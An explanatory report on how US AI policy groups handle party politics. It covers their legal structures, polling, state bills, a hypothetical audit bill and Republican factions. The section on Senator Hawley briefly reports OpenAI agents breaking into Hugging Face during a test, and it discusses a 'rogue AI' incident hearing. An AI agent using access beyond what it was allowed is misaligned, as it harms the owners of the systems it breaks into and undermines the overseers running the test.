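# How AI policy groups manage party politics in Washington

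## Who the groups are and what bipartisan means in Washington

AI policy groups try to shape how governments regulate artificial intelligence. In the United States, most are nonprofits. They write reports, draft bills, brief the staff of senators and representatives, buy advertisements and, increasingly since 2025, spend money on elections. Some want binding rules for frontier AI, the usual term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Others speak for companies and investors who prefer light rules, or a single national rule in place of fifty state ones.

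Many of these groups present themselves as open to both parties, and they have a practical reason to do so. A federal bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate and, in most cases, get the president's signature. Since 2023, one party has controlled both chambers and the presidency only from January 2025 to January 2027. A group with allies in only one party risks being ignored whenever that party loses an election, as the Democrats did in 2024 and the Republicans did in 2026.

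### Nonpartisan, bipartisan and cross-partisan

People in Washington often use these words interchangeably, but each is a different claim that a reader has to check in a different way.

A group that calls itself nonpartisan is claiming to take no side between parties or candidates. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that started in March 2024, calls itself nonpartisan, although its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. The two facts are compatible because the word describes the organization's conduct, not its staff's political past. But any group can call itself nonpartisan without giving anything up.

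A group or bill is bipartisan if it has the support of elected officials or their staff from both parties. The lead Senate sponsors of the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024, which ARI backed, were Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, and Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana. An outsider can easily verify this sponsorship, but the bar is fairly low, since one senator from each party is enough to earn the label. The bill died when that Congress ended, despite its bipartisan sponsors.

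A cross-partisan coalition unites political camps that disagree on most issues but share one aim. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organized the Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose demands include mandatory safety testing of consumer AI systems before release. Its endorsers included the former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. None of them has a vote in Congress, but such a coalition can offer a legislator some protection, because people whom the legislator's own voters trust have already taken the position.

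### What the law lets each kind of group do

Three legal forms matter here. The first two take their names from paragraphs of the federal tax code.

| | 501(c)(3) charity | 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can donors deduct gifts from tax? | Yes | Generally no | No |
| May it lobby for or against bills? | Within limits | Without limit | Elections are its purpose |
| May it back or oppose candidates? | Never | Yes, if this is not its main activity | Yes, without limit, but independently of the candidate |
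| Does the public learn who gave? | Generally no | Generally no | Yes |

Charities may not campaign in elections at all. In *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, the IRS, the federal tax agency, counts even a spoken statement for or against a candidate as a violation if it is made on the charity's behalf. Charities may publish voter guides and hold public forums as long as these favor no candidate. Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a legal guide from Congress's research service, explains that the IRS may revoke a violator's tax exemption and may tax the forbidden spending at 10 percent, with a further 100 percent if the charity does not correct it in time. A charity's officers may still campaign in their private capacity, but not in its publications or at its events.

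The rules on lobbying by charities are looser, partly because the law defines lobbying more narrowly than everyday usage does. The legal definition covers attempts to influence legislation, either by contacting legislators or by urging the public to contact them. According to Chung, it generally excludes testimony that a legislative body has officially requested, nonpartisan research, and contact with government agencies on matters other than legislation. A charity can therefore usually publish a study of how companies test their models, or answer an agency's questions about it, without using any of its lobbying allowance.

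The size of that allowance depends on which test the charity uses. Under the default rule, lobbying may be "no substantial part" of its activities, but there is no exact threshold for "substantial". Many charities may instead choose a numerical test, which lets them spend, tax-free, 20 percent of their first $500,000 of expenditure on lobbying, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity that spends $2 million a year may therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, of which no more than $62,500 may go to appeals to the general public. A charity reaches the $1 million ceiling at a budget of $17 million. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, and one that normally spends more than one and a half times its limit loses its tax exemption.

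A 501(c)(4) faces much looser limits. The IRS allows lobbying to be its primary activity, provided the legislation relates to the group's purpose, and also permits some campaign work, provided that work is not primary. There is no exact threshold for "primary". The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013 and received a record number of public comments, but it never finalized the rules, and Congress has since used spending bills to stop it from writing new ones. Chung adds that a 501(c)(4) must serve the community at large, so a group that mainly benefits one party could put its status at risk.

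Super PACs date from 2010, when court rulings allowed unlimited independent spending on elections. They may raise and spend without limit to elect or defeat federal candidates, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, but they may not give money to candidates or parties, and they must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). They also may not spend in cooperation with a candidate, a campaign or a party, or at their request, according to an archived FEC page, *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers*. But if a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the filing names the 501(c)(4), and the people who funded it can remain private.

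One network often runs a 501(c)(3) charity, a 501(c)(4) and a super PAC because each has a different use. Donors who want a tax deduction give to the charity, which pays for research and public education. When a bill starts to move, the 501(c)(4) can lobby on it without the limits that apply to a charity. The super PAC can then support legislators who voted the way the network wanted. Chung notes that an organization that could qualify as either a 501(c)(3) or a 501(c)(4) has to decide whether deductible gifts or political freedom matters more. Setting up one of each avoids that choice. Founders also have a reason to do this early, because a charity that loses its status through campaigning or too much lobbying generally cannot become a 501(c)(4) afterwards.

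A charity that calls itself nonpartisan, meaning that it takes no side between candidates, is describing a legal duty as much as a choice. The claim does not cover a sister organization, which may be spending money on the same election.

### The main groups

Most of the groups below favor stronger safeguards on AI. The last one represents the industry side.

- Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies Congress for AI safeguards and for limits on exports of advanced chips. Carson founded it with the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend.
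- The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded in 2022, does research and published the 2023 statement in which company leaders and professors ranked AI among extinction risks. Its separate advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI.
- The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, makes grants and campaigns for strict limits on the most advanced AI. Its open letter of March 2023 asked developers to pause for six months.
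- Encode is a youth-led advocacy group that Sneha Revanur started as a student in 2020. It works on bills in Congress and in the states.
- The Alliance for Secure AI is a 501(c)(3) that Brendan Steinhauser, an early organizer of the conservative Tea Party movement and a former Republican campaign manager, started in 2025 to warn the public about advanced AI. In November 2026 it joined other nonprofits in suing several leading AI companies to freeze new models.
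- The Center for AI Policy drafted model legislation to license the most capable AI systems. It closed in 2025 when its funding ran out.
- Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, lead. With its allied super PACs it supports candidates of both parties who favor AI safeguards.
- Leading the Future is a super PAC that started in 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It supports candidates of both parties who favor light regulation and a single national standard.

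Carson appears twice on that list, as head of a lobbying group and of an election group, and such overlaps are common in Washington. The label "bipartisan" is also imprecise. Journalists have called the Alliance for Secure AI a bipartisan nonprofit, presumably because it addresses both left and right. In the stricter sense, the word would mean that officials of both parties support the group.

These groups are often associated with effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with each dollar or hour they give. They compare causes by how many people a problem affects, how neglected it is and how much an extra contribution would help. Many of them conclude that preventing a catastrophe from advanced AI ranks near the top, because it could affect so many people and few were working on the problem when they took it up. Donors and staff from the movement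 have become a major source of support for AI safety work, and opponents of regulation have used this connection in their attacks.

### Who held power from 2023 to 2027

The table gives the seats each party won at the election before each Congress, counting independents with the party they sit with.

| Congress | White House | House | Senate | Some turns in federal AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
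| 118th, January 2023 to January 2025 | Joe Biden, Democrat | Republican, 222–213 | Democratic, 51–49 | October 2023: Biden signs an executive order that makes developers of the most powerful models report safety test results to the government |
| 119th, January 2025 to January 2027 | Donald Trump, Republican, from 20 January 2025 | Republican, 220–215 | Republican, 53–47 | January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order. April 2025: Congress passes the TAKE IT DOWN Act against non-consensual intimate images, including AI fakes. July 2025: the Senate strikes a moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, 99–1. December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws. June 2026: House members release a draft bill that would override state AI laws |
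| 120th, from January 2027 | Donald Trump, Republican | Democratic, 260–173, two seats undecided | Democratic, 56–44 | Takes office on 3 January 2027 |

Much of the middle row concerns preemption, which means a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. When the moratorium came to a vote in July 2025, Republicans held the White House and both chambers, but it still lost 99 to 1. The party that controls Congress decides which bills reach the floor, but on AI, party control has been a poor predictor of how members vote.

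The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 then gave Democrats full control of Congress for the first time since 2023, as NPR reported in *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). By 4 December, Democrats led the House 260 to 173, after the Associated Press (AP) called a Minnesota district that had gone to a recount, according to Commander (2026) in *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*. Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December, so the Democratic total will end between 260 and 262. The final Senate split is 56 to 44, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026). The 56 include two senators who caucus with the Democrats but are not counted as party members, as Hanson (2026) noted in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*.

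AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributed the result to high prices, the war with Iran and concern about corruption, so it would be a mistake to read the election as a verdict on AI. The incoming majority has set its priorities to match, with a plan for the first hundred days that centers on living costs, health coverage and oversight of the Trump administration, according to The Korea Times's *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker of the House, named affordability, healthcare and immigration in an interview that CBS News reported in *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*. An AI bill will be competing with these issues for time in early 2027.

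Even a majority of this size cannot make law by itself. After the results, Trump promised to veto Democratic legislation, and the National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) predicts that he will be able to stop bills that lack support from both parties. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, that is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, which leaves Democrats about 30 representatives and 11 senators short. Most bills also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and as long as that rule stands, Democrats need four Republican votes to get such a bill to the president.

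## What turns an AI bill into a party fight

An AI bill that splits the new Senate by party will usually fall short of 60 votes. Groups that want an AI bill to pass therefore try to predict which parts of it will make legislators react as Democrats or as Republicans. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a 2026 article in *Policy & Internet*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff call these parts partisan triggers and describe four. They looked for the triggers in a survey of state legislators and in AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022.

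### Four triggers and a way around them

The way a bill defines the problem can turn it into a party fight. A bill on software that screens job applicants can address privacy, since applicants may not know that a program is judging them, or it can address racial discrimination. Few legislators have a party position on the privacy complaint, but both parties have had positions on racial discrimination for decades.

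Legislators who agree about a problem can still disagree about which policy tool to use. A law might make a company notify the people affected, report data to the state, or answer to a regulator with the power to punish it. Each option involves more government than the one before, which Republicans usually resist.

Legislators also notice which groups support a bill. When civil rights groups testify for it and trade associations testify against it, a legislator can guess the party line without reading the text. Guessing is harder when the witnesses are university researchers or when companies disagree with one another.

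The policy area also affects whether an AI bill becomes a party fight. Political scientists use the term "policy subsystem" for the committees, agencies, lobby groups and long-running arguments that have grown up around a field such as insurance or policing. A bill that enters one of these fields usually becomes part of those arguments.

AI had no settled policy field of its own in the years the study covered. A facial recognition bill could be about policing, schools, privacy or government purchasing, and its sponsors had some freedom to choose. Jacobson and colleagues call this choice subsystem shopping. It resembles venue shopping, an older term for taking a cause to whichever institution is most likely to help, such as a court instead of a legislature. But subsystem shopping can happen inside a single legislature, because it changes what people think the bill is about. The choice of field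 affects which witnesses appear, which problems they describe and which remedies seem normal, so it also partly determines the other three triggers.

### What state legislators wanted in 2021 and 2022

In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators about AI policy. By early 2022, 129 legislative offices in 44 states had answered, a response rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part. The offices that answered were probably more interested in AI policy than most.

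The parties were close on the general questions. About 65 percent of the legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 96 percent wanted AI to be carefully managed. The parties differed on questions about formal regulation, policing and weapons.

| Share of state legislators who said that... | Democrats | Republicans |
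|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| they would support legislation on data privacy | 70% | 61% |
| governments need to regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |
| risks outweigh benefits in product and content recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

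Most Republicans who did not want formal regulation still wanted the government to play some role. Of all Republicans in the survey, 53 percent preferred that the government monitor AI and offer incentives, and only 8 percent preferred to let companies regulate themselves. Support for building up the government's expertise in AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

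The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap of up to about 18 points between them could be chance. There may therefore be a moderate difference between the parties even where they seemed to agree, such as on regulating now. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is too large to dismiss as chance.

In the same survey, Republican legislators ranked private companies far higher as advisers than Democrats did. But on the ethical and social effects of AI, both parties on average ranked academic researchers and think tanks second among seven kinds of adviser.

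### How five state bills fared

Idaho's House Bill 118 of 2019 concerned software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, at first wanted to require such tools to be free of bias. Supporters told a House committee that the algorithms let racial bias into the courts, but another representative denied that the bias existed. A speaker for the state's criminal defense attorneys said that the existing bail system was the real source of unfairness and that the bill was a solution in search of a problem. There were also doubts that anyone could prove a tool unbiased.

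Chaney and his allies then argued that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor, and that the public should at least be able to see how it worked. After the bill narrowly cleared the committee, legislators removed the bias requirement and kept the transparency rule. The legislature unanimously passed the final law, which opened all documents about the tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. Legislators who disagreed about whether the software was racist could still agree that the state should not use it in secret.

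The edit had a drawback, since nobody now had to show that the tools treated defendants fairly. Other things also helped. Jeff Clayton, who worked closely on the bill and testified for it, ran a trade group for bail insurers, which lose business when judges release defendants without bail. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of an algorithm in Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. That testimony moved the debate from criminal justice toward government use of technology in general.

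A 2019 Illinois bill required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews, and to get their consent. It passed with support from both parties, after a committee stage with no debate. In 2021, legislators considered an amendment that would make employers report the race and ethnicity of their applicants and hires to the state if they let AI alone decide whom to interview in person. A small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provisions and one Republican representative defended it as a modest first step.

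Colorado's 2021 bill on insurance pricing had nearly every feature that turns an AI bill into a party fight. The debate was about racial discrimination. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or asked for drastic changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

A year later, Colorado paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools and set interim rules for its use. Discrimination was only one of several problems discussed, and the bill concerned education as much as policing. Six academics spoke or wrote in its favor. Only two witnesses opposed it, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. An association of police chiefs favored a pause. Some Republicans who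 had fought the insurance bill voted for this one.

The Colorado bills do not fit the common advice that a weaker policy tool wins over Republicans. As Jacobson and colleagues describe it, the insurance law relied on companies to test themselves and report the results, without enforcement, and it got no Republican help. The facial recognition law was much stricter and got some. The problem, the witnesses and the policy field seem to have mattered more in this pair than the tool did, but all of them differed between the two bills, so nobody can tell which one made the difference.

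The study has two further limits that matter to a group drafting a bill. First, it covers only bills that became law, so it cannot show how often a trigger stops a bill from passing. The Colorado insurance bill shows that a bill can survive a party fight when one party has the votes. Second, agreement on a weak law may not last. Republicans may accept a notice requirement because it prevents a stronger law, while Democrats may accept it as a first step toward one. Jacobson and colleagues call this a pseudo-consensus, and the Illinois amendment is their best example.

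### Party gaps since ChatGPT

All of this happened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought AI to wide public attention. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and about 500 in spring 2023. Between the two surveys, the share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, halving the gap from 32 points to 16. The two parties expected similar effects from AI, but Democrats still favored more of the specific policies, which matches the earlier pattern among state legislators.

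Republican and Democratic voters are equally worried about AI. In a 2025 Pew survey, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). In another Pew survey that year, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively.

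That trust seems to depend on who is president. In 2024, under Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. By February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61 percent for Republicans and 74 percent for Democrats. A bill that gives a federal agency wide discretion may therefore lose support in one party and gain it in the other each time the presidency changes parties.

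When pollsters ask only whether government should do more, majorities of both parties usually say yes. A Vanderbilt University poll found that 61 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats favored regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). In a Gallup survey, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Voters agree less on who should be in charge. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, 8 in 10 voters wanted a careful approach, but 28 percent would have the tech industry oversee AI, 26 percent the states and 24 percent Congress.

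The smallest party gaps come from a pollster that advocates AI safeguards, the AI Policy Institute. Its *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which 72 percent of voters in each party supported mandatory safety tests before release. The largest gap was 11 points, on export controls, which Republicans favored more. The institute recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join. Support for federal oversight in the same survey ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on the wording.

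Summaries of such polls need checking against the originals. *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why*, by the consulting firm Penta, reports a steady party gap of 11 to 14 points on five concrete issues, including water, electricity and the siting of data centers, the large buildings that house AI computers. Penta names a poll for each figure, but only two of the five polls clearly concern those issues. The other three measure support for safety review of new models, trust in government and worry about losing a job.

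The 12-point gap on safety review probably comes from an AI Policy Institute poll. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported that 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans in that poll wanted a formal review before advanced models are widely released. But in the institute's June survey, a similar question drew support from 64 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans. Penta's 13-point gap on trust matches Pew's figures for 2026, in which Democrats are the more distrustful party. Averaging these results into one "party gap" hides the fact that many Democrats want the government to review AI models but doubt that this government would do it well, which matters to anyone drafting a bill.

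The partisan gap on data centers also varies between polls. Penta cites Heatmap, an energy news outlet, as finding that 66 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans support a national moratorium on building them. Among Oregon voters, OPB (2026) reported that 77 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of Republicans support a temporary halt. According to Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low*, a July poll found that 53 percent of 2024 Kamala Harris voters opposed a data center within three miles of home, against 33 percent of Trump voters. The gap is 11, 26 or 20 points depending on the poll, so a group that wants to persuade a legislator should use the poll question closest to its own bill.

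### How much voters care

Large majorities can support a policy without caring much about it. In January 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026), the polling firm of the Democratic strategist David Shor, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters, although no issue had risen more over the previous year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* presented the firm's polling as evidence that AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion. Both accounts can be true, because those three issues could be among the ten ranked below AI.

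By the autumn AI had climbed to 22nd, about level with crime. Shor, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, said AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the whole previous year. The newsletter's author, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, still considered that importance low.

Polls around the midterms gave different impressions because their questions differed. In the national survey behind PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. That leaves about 3 in 10 for everything else, including AI. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. Because a voter can call many issues major factors, the top issue is the better guide to why a legislator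 might lose a seat.

Low interest also makes the agreement between the parties fragile. Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to adopt their party leaders' views on polarized issues. Voters who have thought little about AI audits could change their minds quickly if those leaders took opposite sides.

More attention would give Congress a reason to act, but also give each party a reason to claim the issue. There were signs of this in 2026. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won Ohio's Senate race, made data centers central to his campaign. According to CBS News, most voters who opposed having a data center nearby backed Democrats. But neither party owned the issue yet, because most Republicans also opposed having one nearby.

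### An example: outside audits of frontier developers

An imaginary federal bill would require outside auditors to examine every frontier AI model before its release. A new agency would license the auditors and could block a model that fails. The auditors would test whether the model helps people build weapons, whether its developer can keep it under control, and whether it discriminates by race or sex. The sponsors have written the bill as consumer protection law.

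The discrimination test is the part of the bill most likely to divide the parties, given the experience of all three states. Sponsors could drop it, as Idaho did, and have auditors look only for severe misuse and loss of control. No outsider would have to check for discrimination, and civil rights groups would have less reason to lobby for the bill. Sponsors could instead move the test into a separate bill, perhaps one on hiring software, where 52 percent of the local officials in the survey by Hatz and colleagues favored audits for bias. A group mainly worried about catastrophe would lose little from this cut, but some Democratic sponsors would see it as giving up half the bill's purpose.

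The new agency and its power to block releases raise the old argument about the size of government. Voters in both parties seem comfortable with this kind of oversight. In a University of Maryland survey, 82 percent of Republicans and 78 percent of Democrats would let the government audit AI programs already in use and make companies fix problems, although the question concerned programs that make decisions, not frontier models. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported that 74 percent of each party favored safety rules that included approval by a government board before release. Republican state legislators were much warier of formal regulation, and they resemble the people who would vote on the bill more than ordinary voters do.

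A softer version would give the licensing job to an existing office, make companies publish a summary of each audit, and leave the decision to release with the company. It would resemble the company risk assessments that state legislators of both parties supported at similar rates in the study by Jacobson and colleagues, though only 45 percent supported them overall. These changes would weaken the policy considerably, because a developer could publish an alarming result and release the model anyway, and an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. Keeping fines for companies that hide or misreport results would preserve part of the policy, but some of the opposition might remain.

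Sponsors have less control over who testifies. They can invite academics to speak on narrow technical questions and look for businesses with something to lose from an unsafe model, such as banks and insurers. A clause that protects these businesses from lawsuits if they relied on a model that had passed its audit could win them over, but the people harmed would lose a possible claim. Developers would still oppose the bill if they disliked it, and they are now far better organized than Clearview AI was in Colorado.

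The policy field is easier to change. Sponsors could turn the bill into a condition for selling AI to the federal government, which would bring it closer to the public-sector focus that worked in Idaho. But developers without federal customers would then not be audited. Sponsors could instead present the bill as a national security measure. However, Democratic state legislators were more than twice as likely as Republicans to see autonomous weapons as more risky than beneficial, so a bill that seemed to support military AI could lose Democratic votes while gaining Republican ones.

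Sponsors may not have to make all of these edits to win the four Republican senators they need. It makes sense to offer to cut the discrimination test first and the penalties last, and to ask for firm commitments to vote for the bill in return for each cut. Some Republicans voted against the Illinois amendment even though it had no penalties, so sponsors who give up enforcement at the start may weaken their bill and still face the same opponents.

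## Republican factions and what each will accept

Democrats need four Republican senators for most AI bills, and the same argument may not persuade all four, because Republicans disagree about which danger matters most. Some fear that regulators will hold American companies back, some distrust the companies, and others worry mainly about China. A clause that attracts some Republicans can therefore make others oppose the bill. Some legislators belong to more than one of the four camps below.

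### Investors and advisers who want speed

The best-known figure in this camp is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's "czar", or chief adviser, for AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. According to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), Sacks helped build the administration's early policy of moving fast, removing regulatory barriers and treating China, rather than catastrophe, as the main threat. He now co-chairs the president's science council. Its members include Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm backs the super PAC Leading the Future, and Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta.

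Sacks fears a federal licensing office. In a podcast released on 7 November, he predicted that Democrats would create a department of AI that had to approve every frontier model. He expects its regulators to demand changes to the models in the name of fighting misinformation, and he regards such demands as censorship. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) is a partisan account of the podcast, but it quotes him at length.

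Others in the camp suspect that the leading developers want rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and Dossier, a newsletter that supports Trump's AI policy, accused him of seeking a cartel.

Sacks also has money at stake. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reports that government ethics officials required his firm to sell some of its AI holdings but let it keep others. Some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. The article gives no evidence that he did, and his public arguments have been consistent.

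This camp will accept some rules. Sacks said in September that existing laws on product liability and fraud were largely enough for AI, and that companies were responsible for keeping control of their products. The camp has also been open to state laws that protect children. Organizations that agree with it mostly favor light regulation. In *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the White House's proposals for Congress a sensible basis for AI policy. A safety group is unlikely to win this camp's support for licensing, but may be able to keep the camp from opposing a narrow bill on fraud or child safety.

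### Populists and religious conservatives

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri wants AI companies to pay for the harm their products cause. At a hearing he chaired on 30 September, he gave the examples of an AI agent crashing a hospital emergency room or shutting down a bank. His plan, described in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, would make companies liable for recklessly designing an agent and users liable for recklessly deploying one. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards.

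Critics on the right consider this unfair. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compared it to making a carmaker pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars. The comparison fits a company whose customer misuses a model better than the case behind the hearing, in which OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July. Hawley's recklessness standard would also protect a developer that had taken reasonable care.

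Hawley has a separate bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. But he said at the hearing that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. A group can therefore work with him on testing without first persuading him that it does.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee has put more emphasis on children and artists. Her discussion draft of March 2026, the TRUMP AI AMERICA Act, would give AI developers a legal duty of care and end Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Her draft would override state laws only where they conflict with its protections, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an analysis from CSET, a Georgetown University research center. In 2025, Blackburn helped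 defeat the moratorium on state AI laws.

The camp's most prominent voice outside Congress is Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. He endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, as did the Congress of Christian Leaders. In September, he and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both appeared at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

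Technical safety groups have also found an audience here. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, testified at Hawley's hearing. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Painter asked for more public information about what models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave, while Hawley kept returning to liability. METR works with the companies that Hawley wants to make liable, so its testimony is better evidence of access than of an alliance.

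It is hard to say how many Republicans would vote with Hawley. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). But taking a risk seriously is politically much easier than voting for a liability law that the White House and the technology industry oppose.

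### China and defense hawks

Concern about China makes some Republicans favor strict rules on chip exports and oppose rules on AI developers at home. At Hawley's hearing, Senators Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed that the United States had to stay ahead of China. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson used the same argument against a moratorium on AI development and said AI companies could police themselves.

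The hawks have challenged their own president on exports. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are used for advanced AI, to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May. None had shipped by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

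A scandal that month over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, increased the pressure. Lawmakers from both parties tried to add chip controls to the annual defense bill, including a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding restrictions.

ARI's work on chip exports gives it a natural way to approach these members. The defense bill is also a better vehicle than most because Congress passes one every year. But members who support chip controls do not necessarily support safety testing. A group that says the United States must beat China may strengthen the argument that Scott, Ernst and Johnson use against domestic rules.

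### Legislators who write the bills

Representative Jay Obernolte of California and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas have shaped AI bills in Congress, and both want a national standard. In July 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Large developers would have to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. In return, the bill would bar states for three years from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It would also authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Commerce Department's AI testing center.

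Trahan announced a major change on 19 November. Her new version would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Obernolte had not agreed and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Obernolte still hoped to pass the original bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

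Safety groups are divided over the bill. Trahan's office quoted nine organizations that praised it, but when the draft came out in June, one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State Republicans also object. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, wants his state to require safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections. He called three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

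Cruz's record shows why a legislator's general statements are a poor guide to what he will negotiate. He once told his committee that the United States could not let even "supposedly benign" regulation choke innovation, a remark Smith (2026) criticized in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*. Yet by September he was working on an AI bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to a Reuters report relayed by Freedom Bunker, the negotiators wanted to let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in court. If that clause survives, two Republicans seen as friendly to business will have backed a stronger power than Hawley's testing program. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and Thune doubted that the bill would make progress.

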